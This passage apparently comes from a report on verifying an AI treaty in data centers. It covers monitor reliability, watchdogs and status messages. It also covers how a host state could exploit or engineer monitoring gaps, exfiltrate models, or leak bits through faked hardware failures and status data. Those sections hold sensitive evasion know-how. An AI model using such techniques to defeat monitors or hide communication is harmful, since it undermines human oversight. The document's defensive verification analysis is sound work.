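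If a device stores its data locally, a broken link delays the data instead of losing it. The IAEA's cameras keep copies of their pictures, and the 2011 models could fit up to 150,000 on a two-gigabyte card. At one picture per minute, the card would take 104 days to fill, slightly longer than the portable camera's battery would last. At one per second, it would be full in less than 42 hours. Modern cards hold far more, but a device still needs a rule for what to do when its card is full. If it overwrites the oldest pictures, it first destroys those from around the time the link failed, which may show why. If it stops recording, it misses whatever happens next. It could instead delete nine of every ten pictures, which would preserve some evidence from the whole period.

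Once the link returns, the device has to send the backlog along with new data. If it produces data at rate *r* and the link can carry *c*, an outage of length *t* takes

*t* × *r* ÷ (*c* − *r*)

to clear. A typical IAEA system sends 20 to 25 megabytes a day in about half an hour, so it could clear a month's backlog in about 15 hours. The IAEA's guidance says that these systems need no backup connection for this reason.

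Taps produce much more data. With 1,500-byte packets and one 32-byte hash for every 150 of them, a fully used 400-gigabit link would generate about 600 gigabytes of hashes a day, not counting signatures. Sending them takes about 57 megabits per second. If the outgoing connection can carry twice that, the tap needs a full day to catch up after a day's outage. Hashing larger groups of packets would reduce the volume, but each lost packet would then prevent more of the others from being checked.

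If the only copy is stored in the host's building, it can also be lost or destroyed, as happened to some of the IAEA's camera records in Iran. A locked, sealed cabinet may show that someone reached the memory card, but it can't restore the pictures.

### Watchdog timers

Batteries and storage do not help when software freezes. A frozen camera may keep its power light on for months without taking a picture. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, an independent timer that triggers a reset or an alarm unless the device keeps resetting it. Suppose a camera takes one picture per second and its watchdog allows three seconds:

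1. The watchdog starts counting down from three seconds.
2. After the camera's program has taken and stored a picture, it sends a reset signal to the watchdog, which starts again from three.
3. If the program freezes, the signals stop and the countdown reaches zero.
4. The watchdog forces the camera's processor to restart.
5. The camera loads its software again, records that it restarted and resumes taking pictures. The watchdog begins a new countdown.

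If loading the software takes 40 seconds, the monitoring gap lasts about 43 seconds. Without the watchdog, it would last until a technician arrived. The watchdog needs its own clock, because a fault that stopped a shared clock would freeze both the camera and the countdown.

A simple watchdog detects only signals that are late or missing. But a software fault can trap the program in a short loop that sends thousands of reset signals per second and takes no pictures. The countdown then never reaches zero, so the watchdog never restarts the camera. A windowed watchdog also forces a restart if a signal arrives too early. It might accept a signal only between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds after the last one. This catches both the loop and a camera whose clock runs much too fast.

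Neither type detects a program that sends its signals on schedule but does no useful work. This can happen when programmers have a small background routine send the signal once a second, because the routine may keep running after the main program freezes. It is safer to send the signal only after the camera has taken, stored and signed a picture. Even then, the watchdog will not detect a camera that is taking regular pictures of a dark room.

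Restarting doesn't cure every fault. A camera with a failed memory card may keep restarting indefinitely because it finds the same problem each time. Designers can limit the number of restarts per hour and have the device report a fault when it reaches the limit.

Whether a monitor failure stops the facility's computing depends on what the watchdog controls. A watchdog that restarts the monitor leaves the facility running, with a short monitoring gap. One that alerts the verifier also leaves it running, but needs its own power and a way to send a message that the host cannot block or forge. Cankaya lists a similar alarm channel, for taps whose processors disagree, as an unsolved problem. A watchdog wired to a pod's circuit breaker makes the monitor fail-closed, so a frozen camera could cut power to hundreds of accelerators even though the camera has no direct control over them.

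The watchdog can fail too, and the result depends on the type of breaker. Some breakers open when they receive a signal, so the facility would keep running with no protection if the watchdog failed. Others stay closed only while they receive a signal, so a watchdog failure would stop the pod. An agreement that requires a shutdown would have to specify the type of breaker, since the two behave identically until the watchdog fails.

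### Status messages and silence

A verifier abroad cannot learn from a watchdog inside the facility whether a monitor is healthy, so the monitor can send regular status messages, a form of heartbeat. These messages can describe the device's condition, whereas the test packets of a bypass tap show only that a device forwards traffic. Each message might contain the device's identity, battery level, remaining storage and restart count, along with a message number that goes up by one each time. The verifier can use these numbers to detect missing messages and old ones that someone has resent. The device signs each message with a secret key, so the host cannot forge one without extracting the key.

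Suppose a camera sends a message every hour. Number 4,101 arrives at noon on Monday, followed by silence until 8 p.m. on Tuesday. The serial numbers then help to narrow down what happened:

- If numbers 4,102 to 4,133 all arrive, the camera was working and the link had failed.
- If the next message is number 4,102, the camera sent nothing during the silence because it had stopped making messages. Its battery may have died, its software may have frozen, or someone may have switched it off.
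- If number 4,133 arrives but the camera cannot produce the 31 before it, the storage failed or someone erased it.

The camera has to keep its message count in memory that survives a power cut. Otherwise the count would restart from one, and the verifier could not tell how many messages were missing.

During the silence, the verifier knows only that something is wrong, because a dead battery, a cut cable, a deliberate shutdown and a fault in the verifier's own receiver all look the same. The schedule is still useful because the host can't simply switch off a monitor unnoticed. As Cankaya notes, the host would also have to make the equipment forge convincing output to hide the shutdown.

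The interval between messages limits how quickly the verifier can react. The IAEA collects state-of-health data from its remote equipment every night, so a device that fails just after a transfer can go unnoticed for almost a day. That delay may be acceptable at a spent nuclear fuel store, where moving the fuel requires a crane. Accelerators can start a different job within minutes, so a data center would need more frequent messages.

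However, frequent messages could let a dishonest device leak the host's data. It could hide stolen data in the last digits of its battery voltage, just as Cankaya feared that a tap could hide data in its timestamps. If each hourly message contained eight freely chosen bits, the device could leak 192 bits a day. Reporting the battery only as "good" or "low" would leave much less room for hidden data. Signatures could also hide data, because in many schemes the signer picks a random number that could encode it. A scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message avoids this. A device could also fail on purpose to send a single bit. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

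### Reliability in nuclear safeguards

For decades, nuclear inspectors have left equipment unattended in other countries' facilities. The basic requirement in *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) is that a device must work without failure for the whole period between inspections, for example three months. The device must also pass tests for the conditions at its site, and inspectors must be able to recognize falsified data.

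The IAEA's 2014 guidance adds a number. Components of its unattended systems typically run for more than 150 months between failures on average, or about 110,000 hours. This is slightly better than the 100,000 hours assumed for each device in the hypothetical facility. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that a component with an average of *M* months between failures survives for *t* months is

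*e*^(−*t*/*M*)

A device that runs for an average of 150 months before failing has a 98% chance of lasting three months. A single camera could reasonably meet the three-month requirement, but 1,000 such devices would have about 20 failures in that time. The chance that none of them failed would be about two in a billion.

The 150-month average is for a single component, and a complete device contains several. If a camera needed five such components, and the failure of any one stopped it, the camera would last only 30 months on average. A thousand such cameras would fail about 400 times a year, compared with 88 in the earlier estimate. The IAEA avoids much of this problem by duplicating sensors and data collectors, giving each data collector a battery and each equipment cabinet an uninterruptible power supply, and asking for mains power with a backup. The 150 months is also a design figure,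 and the guidance does not include failure rates from actual use.

The nuclear precedent is small. The IAEA maintained about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites in 2011 and had more than 1,400 cameras by 2016, according to Fournier. One camera per pod in the hypothetical facility would mean about 330 in a single building, almost a quarter of the IAEA's worldwide total. The agency also keeps its cameras for a long time. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi wrote in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (2016) that the current generation, first used in 2010, would need replacing from 2025 because its technology would be obsolete. They expected its successor to run for at least ten years after installation.

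Tamper-indicating housings protect the equipment during those years. The current cameras have sealed cores that guard their electronics and secret keys, so outside technicians can replace other parts without casting doubt on the pictures. The electronic seal erases its keys if someone opens its housing. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures that it has enough power to do this. A false alarm would also erase the keys, so a harmless knock could put a working seal out of service.

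Maintenance would bring people to the equipment more often than breakdowns would. The IAEA typically replaces batteries every two to three years. For 1,000 devices, that would mean 330 to 500 battery changes a year, several times the 88 expected failures. The verifier would have to send its own technicians or trust the host's, and the host would have to watch any foreign technicians.

The IAEA relies on the host for many repairs. If state-of-health data does not arrive, the IAEA asks the national authority to have someone on site check the equipment. The operator checks the screen and lights on the server that sends the data, restarts the server if necessary, and then examines the modem and cables. This solves most problems, and the IAEA confirms that data is arriving again. If rivals used the same procedure, the party under suspicion would have to restart the equipment that monitors it.

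## What a violator could do in a monitoring gap

The hypothetical facility has about 88 device failures a year, and most of the resulting gaps would be of little use to a host that wanted to cheat. The danger depends on what the broken device was monitoring, how long it stayed broken, and whether the activity it missed leaves traces. For example, losing the power meter on one pod for a day may not matter, but losing the recorder on an outside link for two minutes could allow enough time to transfer a complete AI model out of the building.

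### Hidden computation

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This figure, like the facility itself, is only an illustration. With 1,000 devices for 100,000 accelerators, each device covers 100 of them on average. If one device is down for 24 hours (86,400 seconds) and the host uses all 100 accelerators for forbidden work, the gap hides

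100 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

All 88 accidental gaps in a year would together hide about 3 × 10²³.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². One gap would hide about a third of the computation in the smallest run that needs monitoring, and a year of gaps would hide about 30% of the computation in the smallest banned run.

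The same draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Running all year, 16 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations. The 88 gaps provide as much computation as 24 accelerators running all year, so a violator could get two-thirds as much unobserved computation by buying 16 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Accidental gaps are also awkward to use because they open about four days apart in different parts of the building. The violator would have to save a secret training run's progress before each repair and move the run to whichever pod lost its monitor next.

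A common-cause failure, in which every device fails together, is far more serious. It would leave the host with 100,000 unobserved accelerators, which perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. One day of this would hide more than eleven times as much computation as all the accidental gaps in a year. The facility would pass the draft's monitoring limit in about four minutes and its ban in about seven hours. After 28 hours it would have matched the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29 days, and a verifier would almost certainly send someone to look before then. Faster accelerators would shorten all these times in proportion.

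Hidden computation grows in proportion to the length of the gap, so cutting the repair time from 24 hours to two would reduce the yearly total from 3 × 10²³ to about 2.5 × 10²². Faster repairs help only if someone notices the failure. A tap that sends stale commitments for 60 days hides as much computation as 60 ordinary 24-hour gaps, and all of it is in the same place, which suits a training run much better.

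The other devices limit what the host can do while a tap is down. The pod's power meter keeps working, so the host needs a false explanation for the electricity, such as a claim that the pod was serving users as usual. Baker and colleagues want each of their six layers of checking, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance on its own. If engineers achieved that, the verifier would lose only one of several sources of evidence when a tap went down.

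### Data that leaves in seconds

Copying a model takes much less time than training one. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100-gigabit links as typical at the edge of a data center. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so it crosses such a link in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹¹ = 80 seconds

At a tenth of that speed, copying the model would take about 13 minutes. At full speed, even a recorder that froze and restarted within 43 seconds, like the camera with a watchdog timer, would miss up to 540 gigabytes, more than half the model. Nothing would be missing afterward, because the original file stays where it was. The only trace might be a burst of traffic in the logs of the host's own network equipment, which the host can edit.

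The more data a host can smuggle out while the monitoring works, the less it gains from a gap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word) its models produce, even if the verifier later reran the computations. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the host could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every accelerator is busy serving users and that the host controls all the outputs. An unmonitored link is 2,500 times faster, but unless engineers close the hidden channel, using the link would get the model out only a few days sooner.

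A gap matters most when the host has a model that it trained or altered in secret, because it probably already has copies of its declared models elsewhere. If the verifier relied only on a gateway, which records only boundary traffic, the host could train a forbidden model over several months with every monitor working, then need only an 80-second gap to send it out. Counting the operations performed during that gap would miss almost all of the harm.

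### Missing chips and altered cables

Removing accelerators is slower and more conspicuous. Someone has to enter the hall, disconnect heavy servers and get them past the guards and any outer perimeter cameras that are still working. A later count can also show that the chips are missing.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2002) lists concealment methods that could defeat such a count, including replacing missing items with dummies, such as imitation fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors leave. A host could likewise fill a rack with empty servers or bring in accelerators from another site for the day. To detect either trick, inspectors would have to test the chips and count them at several sites at once.

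A violator could use chips secretly during a monitoring gap, or steal them and keep using them until someone notices. A hundred accelerators used secretly for one day perform 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, and that use has to stop when monitoring resumes. If the same hundred were stolen and run at a hidden site, they would pass 10²⁴ operations after 289 days. The verifier might have trouble finding that site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that even the IAEA, which is thorough at declared facilities, has no equally comprehensive way to find undeclared ones.

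A failed camera could also give someone time to tamper with the monitoring equipment. An intruder might run an extra fiber around a tap or replace a splitter. Either takes minutes, and a chip count would not reveal it because no chips are removed. Once the camera is working again, the equipment appears normal, and the hidden link can carry data for as long as it stays in place. The taps are useful only if data has no other route, so a short gap in camera coverage can cast doubt on months of commitments that look valid.

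### Forbidden uses of permitted models

Some violations need so little computing that limits on training would never reveal them. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and lists covert influence campaigns, fraud and help with weapons of mass destruction as purposes a treaty might blacklist. The model is legal and already installed, so the host needs no training run or unusual hardware.

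At the rate of 2,000 tokens per second used in the estimate above, a single accelerator produces 7.2 million tokens in an hour, enough for 72,000 social media posts of 100 tokens each. This takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of the draft treaty's monitoring limit. A day-long gap covering 100 accelerators would allow 17 billion tokens, or about 170 million posts.

Power readings would not help much, since a model draws similar power whether it writes advertisements or propaganda, and only the content reveals the violation. For this kind of rule, even a one-hour gap in the record of one pod's tap can be serious, although the host still has to get the output past any working monitors at the facility's boundary.

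The table orders the gaps from most to least dangerous, assuming that the treaty restricts training, chips and uses, and that in every row but the first, all other devices keep working.

| What fails | What the host could do | Time needed | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every device at once | Anything listed below | Seconds to hours | Host's own logs, missing or altered hardware |
| Recorder on a boundary link | Send out a secretly trained model | About 80 seconds per terabyte | Host's own network logs |
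| Camera over taps and cables | Add a hidden link | Minutes | The altered hardware |
| Tap on one pod | Misuse a permitted model | Minutes | Output that crosses other monitors |
| Tap on one pod | Train a forbidden model | Months for a large one | Power use that the declared work doesn't explain |
| Camera over the racks | Remove accelerators | Minutes to hours | Missing or dummy chips |
| Power meter on one pod | Little, while the tap works | No useful time | The tap's record, the building's main meter |

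The order is a judgment, and a narrower treaty would change it. If an agreement limited only the number of chips in each country, the cameras over the racks would matter most and the taps would hardly matter.

### How quickly the verifier would need to know

The IAEA faces a similar question about how long a theft of nuclear material can go unnoticed. It starts from a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, practiced with substitute materials and tested the weapon's other components.

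The IAEA bases its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, on these estimates:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

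The match is only approximate. A state that started with plutonium metal could finish the parts in 7 to 10 days, well before the one-month goal. The agency may also allow more time in countries where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist.

The same reasoning gives very different deadlines for a data center. A copied model needs no conversion and runs as soon as someone loads it onto suitable machines. Even an alarm after five minutes could come too late, so the verifier would have to prevent the copying. Stolen accelerators need a building, power and cooling, and then time to do useful work, which gives the verifier weeks or months. For a site-wide gap, a natural deadline would be the seven hours it takes to reach 10²⁴ operations. Nightly health reports, like those the IAEA collects from its remote equipment, would not reliably meet that deadline.

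These deadlines assume an agreed significant quantity, and none exists for AI. Cankaya wants any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential", but doesn't say how large a consequential evasion would be. The 2026 draft asks readers whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs, how large those runs would have to be, and how to treat inference (running a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

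Existing proposals suggest possible thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. The low end of that definition, for example 2,000 chips for 60 days, is 120,000 accelerator-days, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A year of accidental gaps comes to 8,800 accelerator-days, which is about 30% of the draft treaty's limit and 7% of the low-end figure from Baker and colleagues. Any fixed threshold would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable over time, so the same gap would become more dangerous each year.

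The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity of nuclear material disappears in a short time, from protracted diversion, in which it disappears a little at a time. A site-wide gap resembles abrupt diversion, while a year of small gaps resembles protracted diversion. A verifier that judged each small gap separately might dismiss all 88, so it would also need a limit on their total.

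*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) approaches timing from the strategic side. It models a leading country and a follower that both agree to pause AI development. If the follower cheats, the leader stays paused until it has detected the violation and put its response into effect, or until the agreed pause ends. To restart while still ahead, the leader needs

min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < catch-up time

where *D* is the detection delay, *ℓ* the time needed to respond and *R* the remaining length of the pause. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to close the gap in capability. In the paper's calibration, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, because computing power keeps growing even while both sides comply. Detection and response that took ten months in total would be fast enough on the first day and too slow a year later, if the pause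 still had longer than that to run.

This standard suits a secret national program better than a single gap. A 24-hour failure alone uses little of an allowance measured in months. The failure matters if the host uses it to install a hidden link or send out a model, because the detection delay then continues after the monitor is working again.

### Messages hidden in hardware failures

A host may not need a gap at the boundary if the result of its secret work is small enough. Cankaya and colleagues point out that it could send information by faking breakdowns in its own servers. They call this the failure channel, and it works while every monitoring device is healthy:

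1. An accomplice outside the data center sends an ordinary request to an AI model, which starts to write a long answer.
2. The host converts part of its secret message into a number, say 4,321.
3. The host stops the answer after token 4,321 and blames a hardware fault.
4. The accomplice counts the tokens and recovers the number.

If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, its stopping point can carry at most log₂(8,000), or about 13, bits of information. The host can encrypt its message first so the stopping points look random.

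To estimate how many breakdowns a host could plausibly claim, Cankaya and colleagues use data that Meta published about training its Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned and 419 unexpected. Cankaya and colleagues give the size of the cluster as 16,384 H100 accelerators, which leads to

16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,000 accelerator-hours per failure

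A cluster of 200,000 accelerators would then have about 96 failures a day. At 13 bits each, these failures could carry about 1,250 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough. They found no failure data for accelerators that serve users, so they used a figure from training, which also includes interruptions unrelated to hardware. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which would reduce the daily count from 96 to about 74. On the other hand, the estimate counts only the information conveyed by where an answer stops. An accomplice who sent 1,024 requests at once could also learn 10 bits from which one failed.

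*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures over three months at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. These counts do not give a usable failure rate because they probably cover many more machines than the 9,600-accelerator run the paper also describes. That run spent 97% of its time on productive training, so if all the failures had occurred in it, it would have had only about five seconds to recover from each. About 13% of the failures were implicit, meaning that the system degraded without any explicit fault signal. Meta's engineers also found that accelerator and link failures often appeared as stalled operations without a clear error code. A host that faked a vague breakdown would therefore be imitating a common kind of failure.

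One kilobit is about 150 characters of text. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about five hours. The channel could also carry the result of an enormous computation, such as which of a thousand candidate designs works best. Cankaya and colleagues therefore see the remaining risk as hidden computation inside the facility combined with very slow signaling of its results. A violator could run the computation while the tap on one pod was down, then signal the answer through faked breakdowns days after the tap was repaired.

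One proposed remedy is for the verifier to look for suspicious failure rates in the traffic that the gateway has already hashed. A host that added 96 fake failures a day would double the normal rate, because real failures would continue. The host could avoid doubling the rate by sending fewer bits, or by using hardware more reliable than it admitted.

If the remaining leak were still too large, the gateway could interrupt some answers at random, in a way that outsiders couldn't distinguish from a real failure. The accomplice would then receive false numbers mixed with the true ones. This would slow the channel but not close it, because the host could repeat its message until it got through. The false failures would affect very few users. At full load, the 200,000 accelerators could produce more than four billion 8,000-token answers a day, and doubling the failures would spoil another 96.

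## Telling an engineered failure from an accident

A host that wants a monitoring gap does not have to wait for a device to break. It could cause the failure itself, at a convenient place and time, and report an accident. The argument that fail-open equipment invites such engineered gaps has three premises:

- The host controls the devices' surroundings, including their power, temperature, handling and maintenance.
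- Some devices would fail even if the host did nothing wrong.
- A failure does not show whether anyone caused it.

If all of these are true, a deliberate failure can pass as an accident. In a fail-open design, the accelerators keep running while the device is down. The host also doesn't have to forge commitments, because nobody expects any from a broken tap.

The host only partly controls the equipment's surroundings. If cameras record who touches each device, as Cankaya recommends, handling leaves evidence unless the camera has failed too. The host can cause heat and power problems without anyone touching the device, but these rarely affect one device alone, and neighboring devices may record the same disturbance. Cankaya also warns that a host can rehearse attacks in secret on copies of the equipment and use only those that work reliably. Even then, the host would have to get past every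 layer of monitoring at once, on every attempt.

Some devices are certain to fail by accident, and a host can hide a deliberate failure more easily among 88 accidents a year than among nine.

When a monitoring device goes silent, its last status messages, the entry records and the broken parts can all be evidence of the cause, although the silence itself is not. An engineered failure would therefore pass as an accident only some of the time.

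### Four silent stations in Russia

Treaty sensors have stopped transmitting at a suspicious time before. On August 8, 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test in northern Russia released radioactive particles. Russia hosts stations that sample the air for such particles and send the results to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which monitors for secret nuclear tests. The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on August 10. In a simulation described by The Fiji Times, the plume reached them on August 10 and 11. Two more stations, in Siberia, stopped transmitting after August 13. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that the Defense Ministry operated the stations and conducted the test.

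Russian officials told the CTBTO about "communication and network issues". *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that experts rejected coincidence as an explanation, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) discusses the probability of so many simultaneous failures. That probability depends heavily on whether the stations were independent. If each of two stations is down one day in a hundred, independent faults will silence both on the same day once in 10,000 days on average. If both depend on one network link that fails one day in a hundred, they will go silent together a hundred times as often. The outages were therefore strong evidence of a shared cause, but that cause could have been a network fault or an order from the ministry.

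RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) reported that two stations were transmitting again by August 20. The CTBTO did not comment on the other two. The South China Morning Post quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister as saying that sending the data was voluntary. On that view, even proof that Russia had switched off the stations would not have established a violation. An AI treaty would need to require continuous reporting before anyone could hold a host responsible for interrupting it.

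### Attribution and the covert adversary

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. When a hash does not match the host's data, the cause could be an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. A verifier that excuses every mismatch gives the host less reason to obey the rules, but one that treats every mismatch as a violation will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

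The host in this problem is what cryptographers call a covert adversary. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the idea for computations that several distrustful parties carry out together, such as an auction with secret bids. Earlier protocols mostly assumed either that the parties would follow the rules while trying to learn extra information, which gives weak protection, or that they would do anything at all, which tends to make the protocols slow. A covert adversary lies in between, because it will break any rule but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many businesses and governments.

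They measure protection with a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, the honest parties catch an attempt to cheat at least half the time. The penalty must then be more than twice the gain, by the deterrence rule given earlier (*p* × *C* > *G*). If ε is 0.2, the penalty must be more than five times the gain.

For a broken device, the chance in this rule is the probability that the verifier notices the failure multiplied by the probability that it can then show the host caused it. If a verifier notices 99% of dead taps but can trace only one in five deliberate failures to the host, the combined chance is about 0.2.

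Aumann and Lindell avoid this difficulty by requiring that a protocol almost never flag an honest party as a cheater. Otherwise, they note, a real cheater could blame a technical anomaly. They also require all honest parties to agree on who cheated, because parties that disagreed could not punish anyone. Monitoring hardware can't guarantee that either requirement is met.

The paper also considers a party that claims its computer crashed. An honest party can save each step to disk, restart and continue, so Aumann and Lindell would find an irreversible crash at a critical moment highly suspicious. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to a tap, because a joint computation can wait for a restart but network traffic keeps moving. Even a genuine crash therefore leaves a permanent gap in the record. Aumann and Lindell offer a stricter definition under which a genuine crash never counts as cheating,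 but warn that it may be too demanding to use.

A single failure is weak evidence that someone engineered it. Suppose a protocol tells someone to send a random bit, and that person always sends a 1. No single run exposes the cheating, because an honest person sends a 1 half the time. The verifier of a data center likewise needs to see many failures before it can detect a pattern.

### Counting failures

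The hypothetical facility expects 87.6 accidental failures a year. If they happen independently and at a constant rate, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average:

√87.6 ≈ 9.4

Suppose the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in an honest year. The alarm threshold then lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average:

87.6 + 1.645 × 9.4 ≈ 103

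A host could therefore add about 15 failures in an average year without crossing the threshold. It can also track the total during the year, so if only 80 devices had failed by late December, it could add 23 more.

The verifier can lower the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. The last column assumes that the host decides in January to add 15 failures, whatever else happens.

| False alarms in honest years | Threshold | Chance of an alarm with 15 extra failures |
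|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 failures | 23% |
| 5% | 103 failures | 48% |
| 20% | 95 failures | 78% |

A 5% rate sounds low, but a verifier monitoring 20 such facilities would have about one false alarm a year.

More reliable devices help more than a stricter threshold does. If each device failed one-tenth as often, the facility would expect about nine failures, with a standard deviation of three. The 5% threshold would be about 14 failures, leaving room for only five extra.

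All these figures assume that both parties know the honest failure rate, which nobody knows for new equipment. If the true average were 105 instead of 88, a verifier using a threshold of 103 would accuse an honest host more often than not. Cankaya wants tests before deployment to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A host has a reason to make the equipment look unreliable during those tests, because a higher baseline would make engineered failures harder to detect later. The verifier could guard against this by running identical devices in its own buildings. Two countries that hosted each other's equipment could also compare failure rates, though they might dispute how much of any difference came from climate and maintenance.

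Counting failures can expose a host only if it needs many gaps in monitoring. One failure of a boundary recorder could be enough for the host to send out a secretly trained model, and it would raise the annual total only from 88 to 89.

### Clusters in time, place and workload

The verifier can learn more from when and where devices fail. With 0.24 failures expected per day, three or more in one day should happen about seven times in ten years, and four or more about once in 24 years.

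The location of failures is more revealing. If each pod has a tap, a power meter and a camera, two of the three should fail by chance on the same day in the same pod about once in 48 years across the whole facility. A host that disables a tap and its pod's power meter together, so that data from neither can contradict its account, creates a noticeable coincidence even though it adds only two failures to the annual total.

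The verifier could also compare failures with workloads. Suppose a tenth of the devices monitor pods that run large training jobs, and accidents should cause about nine failures a year in that group. If the host caused 15 more, the group would have about 24, which accidents alone would produce less than once in 10,000 years. The same 15 failures might not raise the building's total enough to trigger an alarm.

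When failures cluster, they probably share a cause, but the cluster doesn't show who was responsible. The same was true when the Russian stations went silent. A leaking coolant pipe can disable every device in a pod. Training jobs may run hotter than other jobs and wear out nearby electronics, so a higher failure rate near them could be accidental. To tell heat damage from an engineered failure, the verifier would need to know how often devices fail near hot machines at sites it trusts.

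The verifier would also have to choose its comparisons in advance. If it tried 20 independent groupings of the data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would find something suspicious in 64% of the years when the operator was honest (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agreement could list a few groupings, such as by pod, by day and by type of declared job, and set a stricter threshold for each.

Workload comparisons also depend on the host's account of what ran where. If the host hides a forbidden job, the verifier sees failures near pods that seemed to be running ordinary jobs.

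### Examining the broken device

A broken device can show what statistics can't, such as heat damage in a part that should have stayed cool. Suppose investigators examine every failed device and recognize an engineered failure with probability 0.2. One such failure escapes notice 80% of the time, but ten all escape with a probability of only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

There is only about a 3.5% chance that all 15 of the extra failures a host could hide in the annual count would pass examination. A host that needs repeated monitoring gaps therefore runs a serious risk of being caught, even if the laboratory test is weak.

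The calculation assumes that each examination is an independent chance to find something. In practice, a host would probably reuse whatever kind of damage had worked in rehearsal. If the laboratory cannot recognize that damage the first time, it may miss it all ten times, and in the worst case the chance of escape stays at 80%. Keeping the broken devices for years would help, because later tests might find what earlier ones missed. Cankaya makes a similar argument about stored network data, that a cheater has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet if the verifier can reexamine old records with new software.

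Laboratories also mistake accidents for sabotage. If investigators wrongly classed 1% of accidents as deliberate, 88 accidents a year would produce about 0.9 false findings. A host that engineered one failure a year would add 0.2 correct findings. About four out of five findings of sabotage would then be wrong, even though the laboratory was right about 99% of accidents. A finding based on one device should probably prompt further questions before any accusation.

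Someone also has to keep the device until the examination, and neither side would trust the other with it. The host could destroy the evidence while it held the device, and Iran and the IAEA have already argued over missing data from damaged cameras at Karaj. If the verifier took the device home, it could read any of the host's data left in the memory or invent signs of tampering.

A passive splitter is the easiest device to examine because it contains only glass and stores nothing. Cankaya wants such optical parts to be hot-swappable (replaceable while the system runs) so that either side can have one taken to a laboratory at any time. A recorder is harder to examine because it handles the host's traffic before hashing it, and Cankaya's design does not allow confidential data to leave the building, even encrypted. The parties could lock broken recorders in a room at the facility, with a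 seal from each side, and examine them there together. Designers could make this easier by holding traffic only in memory that loses its contents without power, and keeping the device's temperature and fault history on a separate chip.

### Devices that fail on purpose for the verifier

The verifier could also design its equipment to fail in a way that sends stolen information home. Cankaya, drawing on work by the cryptographers Yen and Joye, describes how this could happen during a check of the host's data. The verifier programs its computer to return a wrong answer only if it finds a particular file. This doesn't match the other computers' answers, so no verdict leaves the isolated environment. The missing verdict tells the verifier that the file is there, so each such fault leaks one bit.

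A fault can carry more information if its timing also has a meaning. A year has 8,760 hours, so a tap designed to encode data in the hour it goes silent could convey log₂(8,760), or about 13 bits. Fifteen such failures would carry almost 200 bits, not far short of a 256-bit encryption key. This is close to an upper limit for the method, because all the taps would need access to the same secret and the verifier would need to know which failures to read.

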